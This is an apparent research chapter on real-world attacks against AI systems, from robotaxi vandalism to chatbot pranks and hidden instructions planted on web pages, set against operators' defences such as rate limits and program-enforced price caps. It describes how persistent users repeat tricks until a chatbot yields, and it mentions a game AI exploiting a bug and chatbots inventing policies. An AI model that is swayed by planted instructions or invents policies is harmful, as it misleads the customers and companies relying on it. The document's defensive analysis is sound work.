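The man who eggs Waymo's cars in Denver has made about 30 attacks in three months, but a chatbot user who spends half a minute on each try can make 30 attempts in 15 minutes. If a trick works once in every 100 tries and each try is independent, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Those 300 tries would take two and a half hours and cost almost nothing. A system that stops all but 1% of attempts therefore offers little protection against a bored and persistent user, even though that rate would look excellent in a laboratory test.

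The same calculation applies if 300 people try once each, so copying matters. If a video of a trick attracted as many views as Taco Bell's Mountain Dew clip and one viewer in 100,000 tried it, 215 people would do so. None of the case reports counts imitators, but people reused much of one another's wording on the web pages. Khodayari and colleagues sorted their 15,387 cases into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the cases. The most common template appeared on 373 websites, and most of the people who used it probably adapted an instruction they had seen elsewhere.

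Distance also protects the attacker, because nobody can intervene on the spot and the company may know only his username. Drive-through voice ordering is an exception. Customers have to wait in line in a car with a number plate, a few metres from employees who can take over the order. Pranksters there therefore face some of the supervision and inconvenience they would face on the street, and they cannot make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon.

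Hidden instructions also last longer than most graffiti. Of the pages from October 2025 that were also in a web archive from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then. Unlike the New York transit authority with its graffiti, a site owner has no reason to remove an instruction he put there himself. The company whose AI system reads the page cannot remove the instruction, so it can only change how the system treats what it reads.

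Online attackers are at a disadvantage when the company does not let them see the results of their attempts. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as several layers of checks, some of which do not use machine learning. The detector does not decide immediately, and a spammer may never learn which check stopped him. A chatbot has to reply within seconds, so a prankster can see right away whether an attempt worked and adjust the next one.

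## Surveys and incident counts set against the laboratory threat

Researchers have used altered signs to defeat a production car's sign recognition, but the attacks on robotaxis that police and reporters have documented involved eggs, cones, knives and fireworks. This contrast could be misleading, because news stories are a poor sample of what happens. Expert ratings, surveys of people who build AI systems and databases of AI incidents offer a broader check.

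### What experts expect offenders to do

In *A scoping study*, Brown, Johnson and Tuptuk (2025) looked for every crime that might involve connected and autonomous vehicles, which exchange data with other machines and drive with little or no human help. They identified 22 threats from 70 news articles about incidents, 12 academic articles about crime, 35 surveys of security attacks and 29 papers on attacks that the surveys had missed. Experts at a two-day workshop then devised crime scenarios to fill any gaps and added six more threats.

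The experts then rated all 28 threats on expected harm, achievability, frequency and how easy they are to defeat. Vandalism, illegal transportation, vehicle theft, theft of parts and ransom were among the threats with the highest risk ratings. Apart from ransom, which probably requires hacking, these are crimes people already commit against or with ordinary cars. Vandalism presumably rated highly because it is easy and common, not because each act does great harm, although an overall rating is not enough to confirm this.

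Brown and colleagues used 64 papers on security attacks, more than half of them surveys of other papers, but only 12 academic articles on crimes. Researchers seem to have written far more about what a skilled attacker could do to these vehicles than about what offenders actually do.

The ratings are still forecasts. The experts gave them after hearing the results of a review that relied partly on news stories, so if newspapers exaggerate how common vandalism is, the experts may have done so too.

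### What outsiders can reach

An attacker needs some access to a system to compute an adversarial example against it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry, about 9% of them at car makers or their suppliers. Participants described what outsiders could see or change in one of their projects.

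Only 4.1% of participants reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and inspect the model. A white-box attack requires both, because the attacker uses the target model to compute the alteration to the input. The share was 34.6% for attacks that do not require access to the model. Many of these work by trial and error, so the number of inputs an outsider may submit also matters. The table compares the participants' answers with the requirements of 11 published attacks of this kind.

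| Inputs an outsider may submit | Share of participants | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | About 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | About 16% | 0 |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Grosse and colleagues point out that most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 inputs, a limit that only 4.8% of participants reported. This comparison overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 inputs also works on a system that allows 5,000 or has no limit. Adding up the rows gives between 24% and 29% of participants whose systems would allow enough inputs for such an attack.

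A person on the street has less access than this. He can put an object in front of a robotaxi's camera, but he cannot see what label the software gives it. Another 7.4% of participants had projects with similar access, where outsiders could submit inputs but see neither the outputs nor the model. An attacker in that position has to develop the attack on another model and rely on it transferring, which worked in only two of the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tested on production cars.

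The percentages are rough because the researchers recruited volunteers through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and a quarter of the participants left at least one of the main access questions blank. The percentages also measure opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier study that recorded evasion attacks outside the laboratory. But evasion can mean any change to an input that makes a model misjudge it, including a spammer's deliberate misspellings, so such reports do not establish that anyone computed the change.

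A 2020 survey by Kumar and colleagues suggests that many companies were not well prepared to notice attacks. It covered 28 companies in 11 industries, and according to Raff and colleagues, only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Much has changed since then, but a company with nobody working on the problem would probably have mistaken a successful attack for an ordinary error.

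### Eight attacks described as real

Papers on adversarial examples often refer to attacks in the "real world". Raff and colleagues examined eight such cases and asked whether each had happened outside academia, against an unwilling organisation, and with malicious intent. Most of the cases came from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, and the rest came from well-known papers.

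| Case | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| Antivirus software that accepted malicious files | Outsiders who disclosed the flaw |
| A copied translation model | Academics |
| A face recognition company's exposed data and code | Outsiders who disclosed the lapse |
| A printed patch against face recognition | Academics |
| An evaded spam filter | Outsiders who disclosed the flaw |
| A face check at a Chinese government tax office | Fraudsters |
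| Copied search results | Microsoft, according to Google, though Microsoft disputed it |
| A deceived voice recognition check | Academics |

Only the tax office case clearly involved a malicious attacker with a motive. The fraudsters passed the face check using stolen photographs and deepfakes (synthetic images or videos of real people) and obtained $77 million. If copying search results also counts as an attack, two of the eight cases qualify. Neither involved a physical adversarial example.

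Raff and colleagues doubt that anyone would have a reason to use the printed patch. An obvious patch draws attention to a person trying not to be recognised, and its inventors found that it worked much less well on other face recognition models.

Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied only on human effort, such as the Twitter users who provoked Tay. This excluded most casual attacks, so their figure of one in eight is not the share of all attacks on AI that are malicious. Their review supports the narrower conclusion that by 2023 even people who went looking for malicious uses of adversarial machine learning had found very few.

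Other surveys use the word "incident" just as loosely. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) lists attacks on fraud detection, spam filters, self-driving cars and voice assistants among its "notable attack incidents". Researchers carried out all of these as demonstrations, and the survey acknowledges that such attacks had not yet caused widespread financial loss.

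### What incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, mostly from the news. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,366 incidents based on 5,499 reports as of March 2026. Apruzzese and colleagues found no adversarial examples in the database, but they searched it in 2023 or earlier, so their finding does not cover incidents added since.

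*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) classified the 92 incidents then in the database and found some malicious intent in eight. In two of the eight, the supposed culprit was the AI itself. One of these was a video game's AI that exploited a bug to beat human players. People were to blame in the other six, or 6.5% of the 92 incidents.

In three of those six, social media users or content creators got AI systems to show inappropriate material or produce hate speech. The other three were a spoofed biometric check, a theft of cryptocurrency and a fake video of a public official. The spoofed biometric check comes closest to a physical adversarial example, but there are much simpler ways to fool one than computing a pattern.

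Repeating this count today would take much more work. The database is now about fifteen times as large, and Krawczyk and colleagues report that its contributors fill in optional details, such as the attacker's intent, inconsistently. Filtering for malicious cases would miss the unlabelled ones, so a researcher would have to read the entries.

Definitions can also exclude casual attacks. One classification scheme used with the database counts an event as an AI harm only if somebody or something was harmed and the harm was directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. That would include a passenger trapped in a robotaxi that will not drive away from an attacker, but probably not a delivery robot that someone kicks over, because the robot's behaviour did not cause the damage. Vandalism can therefore be common but rarely appear in a database of AI harms.

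ATLAS is limited in a different way because it mixes crimes with exercises. One of its case studies describes a physical attack on a commercial face identification service. PromptRiskDB's copy of the record, *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, labels the case an "Exercise" and names MITRE's own red team, which attacks systems to test them. The attack took ten steps, including conventional hacking steps such as finding valid accounts. The case is good evidence that a skilled team can carry out such an attack, but no evidence that a criminal has done so.

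Krawczyk and colleagues cite a count of 89 "real-world" attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. ATLAS includes exercises, so this is not a count of crimes.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) grades each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, with Realized reserved for those that real attackers have used. For example, it grades the general technique of acquiring public AI material that could help with an attack as Realized, but acquiring public datasets in particular as Demonstrated, and looking through a target company's technical blogs as only Feasible. A technique can be graded Realized after a single case, so the grades do not show how often attackers use it.

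The catalogue also reflects the interests of its contributors. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for helping with a recent expansion. These include banks, security firms and software companies, but no robotaxi or delivery robot operator. The expansion added more than 45 techniques and more than 20 case studies, with a focus on language models and AI agents. MITRE has also made cases easier to submit and now updates ATLAS every month, so the number of cases could rise even if attacks did not.

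### Why vivid incidents are over-represented

An incident enters a news-based database only if somebody notices it and tells a journalist, and an editor wants the story. A burning robotaxi easily meets all three conditions, but editors usually don't want a story about a kicked delivery robot.

Suppose that in one year vandals kick 1,000 delivery robots and burn ten robotaxis, and that newspapers report 1% of the kickings and 80% of the fires. A database built from news reports would then contain ten kickings and eight fires. The two would look almost equally common, although kickings were 100 times as frequent. Real incidents can also go mostly unreported. Waymo's investigator reported fewer than a quarter of the Denver eggings to the police.

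News outlets are also more likely to cover the first prank on a new kind of machine than the fiftieth, so a database could show attacks declining after a product's first year even as they became more common. When editors become more interested in AI, attacks can appear to increase even as they become less common. The database's growth from 92 incidents to 1,366 therefore doesn't measure how much more harm AI is doing.

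The bias towards vivid stories affects the evidence on physical adversarial examples in two ways. If anyone recognised that a criminal had fooled a robotaxi with a computed pattern, the press would very likely cover it, so the absence of such stories is fairly good evidence that recognised attacks are rare. But an unrecognised attack would look like a car missing a sign, which the press would have little reason to cover unless someone was hurt.

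A search that finds no attacks is weaker evidence of their absence when a smaller share of attacks gets reported. If one attack in ten reached a database, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none after 28 attacks. If only one in 100 did, the chance would be the same after about 300 attacks. An empty record is therefore much stronger evidence against thousands of attacks a year than against a few dozen.

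### Four explanations for the thin record

Computed attacks might be missing from the record for at least four reasons, and each implies something different about what operators would find if they looked.

| Explanation | What operators would find |
|---|---|
| Few people want to make the software misread things | Few attempts to do so by any method |
| Cruder methods work well enough | Many crude attempts, with computed ones appearing only after the company blocks the crude ones |
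| Computed attacks fail on real products | Altered objects that the software read correctly |
| Attacks succeed, but nobody notices or reports them | Altered objects behind errors that the company had put down to chance |

Lack of motive explains the street cases better than those involving automated checks. The man in Denver wants robotaxis to stop, and they do so when their software correctly recognises his cones. But the Chinese fraudsters had to fool a face check, and the money gave them a strong reason to work at it.

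People who have attacked real products give some support to Gilmer and colleagues' argument that attackers have easier alternatives to adversarial examples. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to AI systems with millions of users. They concluded in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) that much less sophisticated attacks were more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. This is one team's judgement from several years ago, not a count of attacks, but the team knew far more about the systems than an outsider would.

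Evtimov and colleagues also found that computed attacks were unreliable. When they showed physical adversarial examples to systems that process video, the software's answer varied widely from frame to frame, coming close to what the attacker wanted in some frames and showing no effect in others. Even attackers who knew every detail of a system seldom succeeded on the first attempt. A casual attacker who copies a pattern and sees no effect is unlikely to spend long finding out why.

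The hardest possibility to rule out is that attacks go unnoticed. Krawczyk and colleagues write that many attacks on AI systems go unreported or are discovered only after the system is in use. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about a successful attack, since publicity could invite imitators and worry customers.

An operator could test this by examining the images that caused a random sample of errors. For a misread road sign, somebody could also inspect the sign.

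That audit would miss attacks that failed, so testing whether computed patterns fail on real products would also require a sample of correct readings and take much longer. If one sign in 10,000 carried a computed pattern, inspectors would have to check about 30,000 signs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Evtimov and colleagues suggest treating answers that change abruptly between video frames as a possible sign of attack. An operator could save time by examining those cases first, although rain, glare and passing lorries would presumably cause many false alarms.

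*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a standard form for reporting AI security incidents. Such a form could reveal attacks that companies now keep to themselves, but not those they have failed to notice. The form's sample answers distinguish an attacker who altered an input until it passed a security check from a user who did not know the system's limits. The form also covers which security measures were in place, whether someone got around them and whether other AI systems might be affected.

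To find out whether people forgo computed attacks because their motives are weak or because cruder methods are easier, researchers need to watch what happens after a company blocks a crude method. If people wanted the effect badly enough, some should switch methods, and computed attacks might then appear. If the attempts stopped, the motive was probably weak.

On current evidence, few laboratory-style attacks have been recorded on the street mostly because attackers have easier alternatives and the attacks are unreliable. Tests or documented cases directly support both explanations, and neither requires assuming that companies have overlooked many successful attacks. The conclusion is less certain for automated checks that accept uploaded pictures, because an attacker can try repeatedly in private and a successful attempt may leave no trace except a wrongly approved customer.

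### Whether AI tools give casual attackers more skill

The strongest reason not to rely on the past record is that AI may do the technical work for people who could not do it themselves. Raff and colleagues note that ordinary people embarrassed Tay and a Google image classifier without special methods, and ask how dangerous attacks could become if machine learning automated the search for weaknesses. They also expect that if a company improves only its conventional security, an adversarial attack will eventually become the easiest way in. If they are right, computed attacks have been rare only because other routes were easier.

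Krawczyk and colleagues go further, writing that accessible AI tools may let even people without technical knowledge carry out complex attacks. They cite another paper for this claim and offer no evidence of their own. The passage is about phishing, malware, deepfakes and attacks that overload websites. Most of these are what Hayward and Maas call crimes with AI, and many do not target AI systems.

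The tax office fraud is a better example because the target was an automated check. The fraudsters had to make a still photograph of somebody else respond like a live person, and they presumably relied heavily on deepfake software to do it. They may have needed little understanding of how the face check recognised people. The case also shows that a new tool can defeat an AI system without producing adversarial examples.

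In the earlier comparison of designed and crude attacks, 200 hours of development was worthwhile only after 12,000 uses. If an AI assistant cut development to two hours, 120 uses would be enough. A prankster acting alone is unlikely to reach either number, but a group sharing a file online could easily reach 120.

Making attacks easier to develop matters much less on the street, where a designed attack may be no faster to carry out than a crude one. An AI assistant also cannot inspect a car maker's secret software, although it might help a patient attacker run more experiments or find patterns that transfer better.

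AI tools also weaken the link between an attacker's skill and the sophistication of the attack. Until now, a defender could reasonably assume that a bored teenager would use simple methods. If software supplies the method, the teenager still has a casual attacker's motive, patience and budget, but may carry out an attack that only a specialist could have designed a few years earlier. Defenses that rely on attackers being impatient or afraid of getting caught should still work, but those that rely on their ignorance may not.

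If AI tools are making this difference, computed attacks should become common first against checks that accept uploaded pictures, where each attempt takes almost no money or effort and the attacker quickly learns whether it worked. They should reach robotaxis and delivery robots later, if at all. An increase limited to uploaded pictures would therefore be weak evidence of a growing threat to vehicles.

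## Defences that operators have tried

Waymo has withdrawn cars from service, watched passengers, called the police and tried to make its depots quieter. Researchers have tested robots that run away from children or shout at them. Few operators publish how well their measures work, so most of the evidence comes from court rulings, news reports and laboratory experiments. Many of the measures also have drawbacks for passengers, neighbours or passers-by.

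### Effort: withdrawing cars and locking robots

After crowds burned several Waymo cars in Los Angeles in June 2025, the company stopped serving the city centre. It expected more unrest at nationwide protests the next weekend. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Santa Monica shooting is the latest violent incident involving Waymo’s vehicles* reports that Waymo then suspended service across Los Angeles and in five neighbouring places, and temporarily grounded its cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

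Pausing service protects the cars because vandals can't burn them on the street while they are in a depot. It is harder to know how many attacks this pause prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened to cars left in service. Passengers lose their rides and the company loses fares. If each car takes $300 a day, keeping 100 cars off the road for a day costs $30,000, which is worthwhile if it has at least a 15% chance of saving one $200,000 car. That chance seems plausible for cars a few streets from an angry crowd, but less plausible for cars in Atlanta after a fire in Los Angeles.

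Keeping cars in service during a large event can also cause trouble. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars blocked traffic and drove over lit fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. The mayor asked the state for rules on autonomous vehicles at major events, but apparently not for a full ban. Waymo replied that it had successfully served some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup games. Pausing service on such evenings would protect the cars and keep them out of other people's way, but it would make rides unavailable when many people want them.

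Delivery robots carry meals in locked compartments, which do not protect the robot itself. Locks and immobilisers greatly reduced theft of the cars fitted with them, but robot operators do not seem to have published figures on how well their compartments prevent theft.

### Effort: detecting a blocked camera

Someone can block part of a camera's view of the street by covering the lens, without knowing anything about the software. In *REVIVE*, Choudhry and Das (2026) tested a system that detects such an obstruction and tries to restore the missing part of the picture. They added artificial obstructions, typically covering 10% to 30% of the picture, to ordinary driving photographs. They then ran an object detector on 500 pairs of clean and obstructed pictures.

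Their main measure was recall, which here means the share of objects the detector found in the clean picture that it also found in the altered one.

| Picture given to the detector | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Obstructed, with no repair | 0.588 |
| Repaired from a perfectly aligned clean picture | 0.967 |
| Repaired from a clean picture shifted by 2 pixels | 0.802 |
| Repaired from a clean picture shifted by 20 pixels | 0.595 |
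| Repaired automatically, with no quality check | 0.304 |
| Repaired automatically, with a quality check | 0.608 |

The detector missed 949 of 2,295 objects when the view was obstructed, and 72 after the best repair. But that repair copied the missing part from a clean picture of the same scene, which a moving car would rarely have because the obstruction stays on the lens while the view behind it changes. Choudhry and Das therefore treat 0.967 as an upper bound, and by their figures even a shift of two pixels loses much of the benefit.

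Automatic repair without a clean picture did more harm than good. The system used a simple filter for scattered spots and an image generator for larger gaps. A generator fills a gap with plausible scenery, so it can add a car that isn't there or leave out a real one. It also took more than eight seconds per picture.

The quality check rejected about three-quarters of these repairs, which brought recall back to slightly above its level without repair. Even this small gain is uncertain on the road, because the check compared the detector's results with those for the clean picture. Choudhry and Das leave a version that works without a clean picture to future research.

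Detecting an obstruction looks more useful than repairing the picture. The system distinguished obstructed pictures from clean ones with 97% accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 3% of clean pictures, a camera that takes ten a second would produce a false alarm about every three seconds. But paint or mud stays in place, so the software could raise an alarm only after flagging many pictures in a row. The car could then rely on its other sensors or stop somewhere safe for cleaning.

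These results come from artificial obstructions on a single camera, and real paint and mud have different textures and edges. A robotaxi also has other views of the same street. Waymo's cars carry as many as 29 cameras, according to NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), so a car may still track the two-fifths of objects that one obstructed camera misses.

### Risk: watching the passengers

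The clearest public example of remote staff dealing with misuse is from San Mateo in July 2026, when two 15-year-olds drank and fired toy guns in a Waymo car. InsideEVs reports that Waymo's staff phoned the emergency services at about 2 p.m. after seeing the passengers fire the toy guns out of the car. *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, 2026) says the company then remotely sent the car into a car park. The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026) adds that a Waymo employee told the teenagers the car had mechanical trouble, apparently to keep them there until officers came.

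The staff ended the misuse, and nobody was hurt. The police released both teenagers to their parents, though charges remained possible. But one success does not show that cameras discourage other passengers.

The police response could also have ended badly. A police spokesperson told NPR that the department had received a call about a "firearm" fired from a moving vehicle. Petrow-Cohen (2026) reports in *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* that a video shows at least five officers and a dog approaching the car, with the officers' weapons raised. The passengers' guns fired soft water beads. A taxi driver might also have mistaken them for firearms, but would have had a better chance of noticing that they were toys.

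Waymo declined to comment on the case and sent its policy instead, according to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns*. Under the policy, support staff may watch live video "in more urgent circumstances" and the company may share some data with the police. Waymo also uses the cabin cameras to check that cars are clean and to find lost property. It denies using facial recognition to identify people.

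The experts NPR interviewed disagree about how much monitoring of passengers is justified. Bruce Schneier, who studies security and privacy, compares the cameras to a taxi driver's rear-view mirror and thinks a company has good reason to find out who slashed its seats. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies information technology at MIT, doubts that passengers know they are being watched or how the company will use the recordings. He also disputes that monitoring is necessary, because privacy-protecting technology exists. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, points out that a car with nobody else in it feels private.

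Schneier's comparison works better for live supervision than for recordings. Drivers mostly forget what they see in the mirror, while a company can keep a video, search it and share it. An operator could delete recordings soon after an uneventful ride and keep most of the security benefit, though it would lose evidence of any damage it discovered later.

Cameras on the outside of the car record people who never agreed to ride in it. In 2025 the police in Los Angeles used video from a Waymo car to investigate a hit-and-run. NPR reports that people who vandalised Waymo's cars during protests that year were apparently angry that the police might use such video, although there is no evidence that the police used any from the protests. Waymo says its cars just "happened to be present". If the cameras did contribute to the anger, they provoked some attackers as well as being a deterrent.

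The recordings do not necessarily help passengers either. The man trapped in a Waymo car in San Francisco's Marina District in May 2026 asked for the video of the attack, but the company refused. Barmann reports that the police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges.

### Risk: bystanders, police and courts

A robot can also move towards people who might protect it. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) reports that children in a shopping centre swore at a robot, repeatedly blocked its path and sometimes kicked or punched it. The researchers therefore had the robot move towards adults or a busier area when it was at risk, which reduced the number of cases of abuse. Asking the children to stop, whether politely or forcefully, did not seem to help.

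Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that a robot that runs away has to interrupt its work, so the children still disrupt it. A delivery robot that fled each time would bring the food late. The method also depends on who is nearby. Adults in a shopping centre may be the children's own parents, who can act as handlers as well as guardians, but the crowd that cheered while a robotaxi burned in Chinatown would not have helped.

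Robots might also persuade bystanders to step in. Nishiwaki and colleagues describe laboratory studies in which a robot's emotional reactions, or those of other robots nearby, prompted people to help. The studies used small robots and few participants, so they do not show what would happen on a street at night.

Operators can also report attackers to the police. Prosecutors have brought charges in San Francisco but not in Denver, and neither outcome shows whether prosecution deters other attackers. Publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the market for denial-of-service attacks.

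### Rewards: cleaning, reactions and offers

Waymo takes egged cars out of service and cleans them, as New York's transit authority did with its subway cars. The company has not published evidence on whether faster cleaning reduces attacks.

Some people bother machines because they enjoy the reaction. Nishiwaki and colleagues had 23 Japanese schoolchildren meet a patrolling robot in a laboratory. An adult helping the researchers encouraged the children to obstruct it, and most then did so by themselves. Each child met four versions of the robot, one that stayed calm and three that showed different kinds of anger.

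Only the "furious" version, which shouted and swung its arm, clearly reduced how often children obstructed the robot. They obstructed it 2.91 times on average, 37% less than the calm version's 4.65. The versions that scolded or sulked had no significant effect. No version significantly reduced the total time children spent in the way, perhaps because a few carried on for a long time whatever the robot did.

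In interviews, 13 of the 23 children said they had been curious about the robot's behaviour or amused by it. One found its anger "a little amusing". The robot's anger may therefore frighten some children and entertain others, and a group of drunk adults might enjoy it more than a child alone in a laboratory. A dull response could work better on such a group, but the experiment did not test that.

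Nishiwaki and colleagues are unsure whether robots should show anger. They suggest that limited anger might be acceptable in a school if parents and teachers agree, because letting children mistreat a robot there could encourage bullying. They also raise the opposing view that a machine should never scare people, and ask who would be responsible if it frightened a child too much. An operator running a robot on a public pavement could not get every parent's consent.

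The most promising way to reduce the reward for abusing a chatbot is to limit what it can give away. The language model can handle the conversation while an ordinary program controls prices, refunds and quantities. If a customer talks the model into offering a car for a dollar, the program rejects the sale because the price is below the minimum. A similar program could refuse an order for 18,000 cups of water. Clever wording doesn't get around the limit, because the program does not interpret the conversation.

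This defence protects a company's money better than its reputation, since a prankster can still post a screenshot of an absurd offer. The company may also still owe money to a customer who believed the chatbot, as courts have made businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invented. A company could reduce that risk by having the program supply the exact text for prices and policies. Customers with unusual problems would then get less help from the chatbot and have to wait for a person.

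### Limits on attempts, accounts and human approval

A rate limit caps how often one user can try. In the earlier example of a trick that works once in 100 attempts, 300 attempts take an afternoon and give a 95% chance of success. With a limit of 20 attempts a day, the chance of success on the first day is 18%, and 300 attempts take 15 days, which is longer than most bored people would keep trying.

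But somebody with 15 accounts could still make all 300 attempts in one day. The limit therefore depends on accounts being hard to get in bulk, for example because each one requires a phone number or the payment card that Raff and colleagues suggest. It also does not stop 300 people who see a video from trying the trick once each. Requiring accounts inconveniences honest customers, who have to identify themselves to ask a simple question, and requiring a card excludes people who do not have one.

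About 29% of participants in the survey by Grosse and colleagues reported a project that limited how many inputs outsiders could submit. The researchers did not ask whether these limits had reduced attacks.

Human approval is practical only for a small share of decisions. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and 2% of them end in a refund. If an employee takes a minute to check each refund, checking them all takes three hours and 20 minutes a day. Checking every conversation at the same rate would take about 167 hours a day and defeat the purpose of having a chatbot.

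Employees at drive-through restaurants already take over some orders from the AI, but the chains have not published how many pranks this stops. Restaurants save money when employees take over fewer orders, but a restaurant worried about pranks might sometimes want them to take over more.

### Provocations: the dispute in Santa Monica

The best-documented conflict over provocation began in November 2024, when Waymo started charging cars at two lots on Broadway in Santa Monica. Neighbours complained of beeping from reversing cars, humming, flashing lights, workers talking at night and traffic in an alley. In early 2025 some of them blocked Waymo's cars with traffic cones, parked cars and their bodies. Waymo called the police at least six times and asked for a restraining order against one protester, but a judge refused, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press.

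Waymo also tried to reduce the nuisance. *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) lists barriers and plants to block light and sound, limits on vacuuming at night, changes to traffic flow, and software updates that made reversing quieter and turned off lights during charging. The city replied that Waymo had rejected other changes that would not have required closing overnight.

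These measures did not end the dispute. In November 2025 the city council voted 6–0 to stop work at the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo did not comply and sued the city, arguing that its permits allowed charging at all hours and that state law limits a city's power to interfere with charging stations. The city countersued. On 27 July 2026 a judge ordered the lots to close overnight until the trial. The judge found that the efforts to reduce noise, light and traffic had not been "sufficiently successful" (Casuso, 2026, *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations*).

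An appeal court temporarily suspended the order in August. The city attorney stressed that the judge's findings still stood, according to Santa Monica Lookout's *Waymo Can Operate Lots Overnight for Now* (2026). In September the appeal court extended the suspension until it decides the appeal. *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) describes this as overturning the order, but the text it quotes only suspends the order.

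The judge was deciding whether residents could enjoy their homes, and nobody has published a count of blockades before and after the changes, so the case doesn't show whether quieter cars attract fewer attacks. It shows that some people who obstruct robotaxis have a specific complaint, which an operator can address more easily than a general dislike of AI. The operator would probably have spent less by choosing a site away from bedrooms than it did on two years of argument.

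Legal action against neighbours can provoke them. MyNewsLA's *Judge* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge allowed Waymo's lawyers to question a resident under oath and ordered her to hand over documents. She had given the court a statement about how the lots affected her sleep. Testing an opponent's evidence is normal in a lawsuit, but it may discourage other neighbours from complaining through official channels.

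Delivery robots can provoke people by taking up the pavement. An operator could choose routes with wider pavements, avoid busy hours or make its robots give way sooner, though this would slow deliveries. These changes would also help people with wheelchairs or pushchairs, so they could be worthwhile even if they did not reduce vandalism.

### Excuses: rules for riders and clearer laws

Rules remove excuses only if people know them and the company enforces them. According to The Next Web, California's regulator has asked Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars, and a union of ride-hail drivers had already complained about the issue. The two 15-year-olds in San Mateo still got a ride. Stricter checks on who enters the car could prevent this, but might require the kind of identification that privacy advocates oppose.

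A clear notice at the start of each ride would be less intrusive. It could state the rules and explain when staff may watch, which would partly answer Acquisti's objection about consent. Britain's adverts warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal seem to have deterred people searching for services that carry them out. A notice in a robotaxi would reach passengers but not people on the street.

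Clearer laws might help with attackers outside the car. If the law counted a vehicle's hours out of service as a loss, prosecutors could act on eggings like those in Denver. But a law written too broadly could also criminalise a resident who briefly blocks a noisy depot or a pedestrian who stands in front of a delivery robot.

### Stopping for people who mean harm

Robotaxis stop for people, so two men in the Marina District were able to hold one in place while they smashed it. Barmann reports that for about ten minutes the passenger could not even sound the horn.

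Operators could let the software drive away from an attacker, but it would have to recognise attackers very reliably. Waymo's cars have had about one known attack for every 4.2 million miles. If the software mistook an innocent pedestrian for an attacker once every million miles, the car would try to escape from about four innocent people for each real attacker. Even if attacks were ten times as common as the known cases suggest, about three in ten escapes would be mistakes. The person mistaken for an attacker could be a child or somebody who had fallen against the car.

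A remote employee could approve each escape after checking the car's cameras. That would prevent many mistakes, but the employee would have to answer within seconds and might not see a person lying close to the wheels. A company could limit the risk further by letting the car move only slowly and away from everyone its sensors can detect, but the car would still be stuck if people surrounded it.

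Other measures would help passengers without putting pedestrians in danger. Passengers could have a button that sounds the horn or a loud alarm, connects them to an employee at once and alerts the police. It is uncertain whether an alarm would drive attackers away, since there isn't good evidence that even burglar alarms work on their own, but it would at least tell people nearby that someone was inside the vehicle.

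Stopping can be unsafe even when nobody is attacking the car. Waymo's cars caused gridlock during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 because they could not get through junctions where the traffic signals had failed. A car that copes better with unusual situations would be safer in an emergency and harder for a prankster to strand with a few cones. Safety and security conflict most directly when a person is touching the car or standing just in front of it.

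### Self-defence against robots

The law may even allow people to damage a robot in self-defence. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) explains that self-defence in the United States generally requires a reasonable belief in imminent physical harm and a proportionate response. A mistaken belief can still be reasonable. A robot is property and has no right to protect itself, so a person may be justified in destroying one in response to a fairly small threat.

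In one hypothetical case, a robot quietly follows someone walking home alone at night. It keeps a constant distance to be polite, but the walker feels stalked and may hit it in self-defence when it suddenly speeds up to pass. Both have behaved reasonably, and an operator could have avoided the damage by making the robot's intentions easier to read.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that robot companies say publicly that a person's safety matters more than a robot's, even if the robot is destroyed. They also want researchers to look for robot behaviour that people interpret consistently, and to study how attitudes differ between groups, especially marginalised ones. Police robots, for example, have often patrolled poor, Black neighbourhoods, where residents may have more reason to feel threatened.

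Such a statement could give vandals an excuse, when situational prevention aims to remove excuses. The legal test for self-defence limits this danger because the harm must be imminent, which rules out egging a parked car or kicking a robot after it has gone past. American courts have also not accepted an invasion of privacy as grounds for force. But a man who tips over a robot with no witnesses could claim that it frightened him, and footage from the robot's cameras might be the only evidence against him.

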